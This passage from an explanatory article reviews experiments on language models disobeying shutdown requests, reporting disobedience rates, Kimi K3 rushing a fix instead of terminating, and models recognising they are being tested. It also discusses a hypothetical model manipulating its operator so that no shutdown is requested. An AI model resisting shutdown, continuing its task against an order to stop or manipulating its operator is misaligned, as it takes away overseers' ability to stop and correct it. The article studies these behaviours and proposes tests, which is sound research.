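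The wording of the shutdown request alone made a large difference. Without the check, the seven models together disobeyed 3.1% of the overseer's requests on Terminal-Bench 2 but 31.1% of those warning that the token budget, the amount of text a model may process, was nearly used up. Both kinds of request told the model to terminate immediately. When Kimi K3 received the budget warning in the main runs, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

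Models also disobeyed for reasons other than doubt about the sender. When a check was available on Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of the disobedient responses called the request suspicious, and few of these came from models that had checked. In another 22.0%, the model put its task first. In a third set of tests, which used recordings of real developers at work, 60.8% of the disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so more information about the sender cannot remove that kind of disobedience.

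### Why these tests do not settle the question

In the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty about what the human wants, so a test of this would have to vary that uncertainty. The language-model experiments vary a sentence in the instructions without controlling or measuring the model's uncertainty. When Grok 4's resistance fell from 72% to 2%, the model may have become surer of what the user wanted, or it may just have followed the more emphatic sentence.

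The models also had no option that corresponds to waiting in the off-switch game. In the maths test and in the work of Biyani and colleagues, a person or a program has already decided to shut the model down, and the model either stops or doesn't. A model that always obeyed shutdown requests might still act unilaterally when nobody sent one. Biyani and colleagues point out a similar gap in their test, where a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score.

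How often a model resists shutdown is also weak evidence of its motive. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) has a small model choose between stopping a process and keeping it running. He treats the choice to keep it running as a description of behaviour in the test, without implying that the model wants to survive. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. On average, the judges put the probability at 95% for SWE-bench Verified and 98% for Terminal-Bench 2, the only two sets of tasks on which the researchers ran the version without a check. These scores measure the judges' assessments, which may differ from those of the models under test.

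No known experiment directly tests the counterexamples of Garber and colleagues. The bug-fixing game would be a natural place to start, because software assistants already do this kind of work. Researchers could tell a language model the payoffs and the odds, then replace the full bug counter with the less informative one and change nothing else. If the model plays optimally, it should ask half as often.

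Many models might ask every time with either counter, because their training rewards them for seeking permission. That would mean habit matters more than the incentives in the game. If a model did ask less often with the poorer counter, researchers would still have to check that it hadn't misread the payoffs. They could ask it to calculate each option's value before choosing, and compare its answers with the correct ones.
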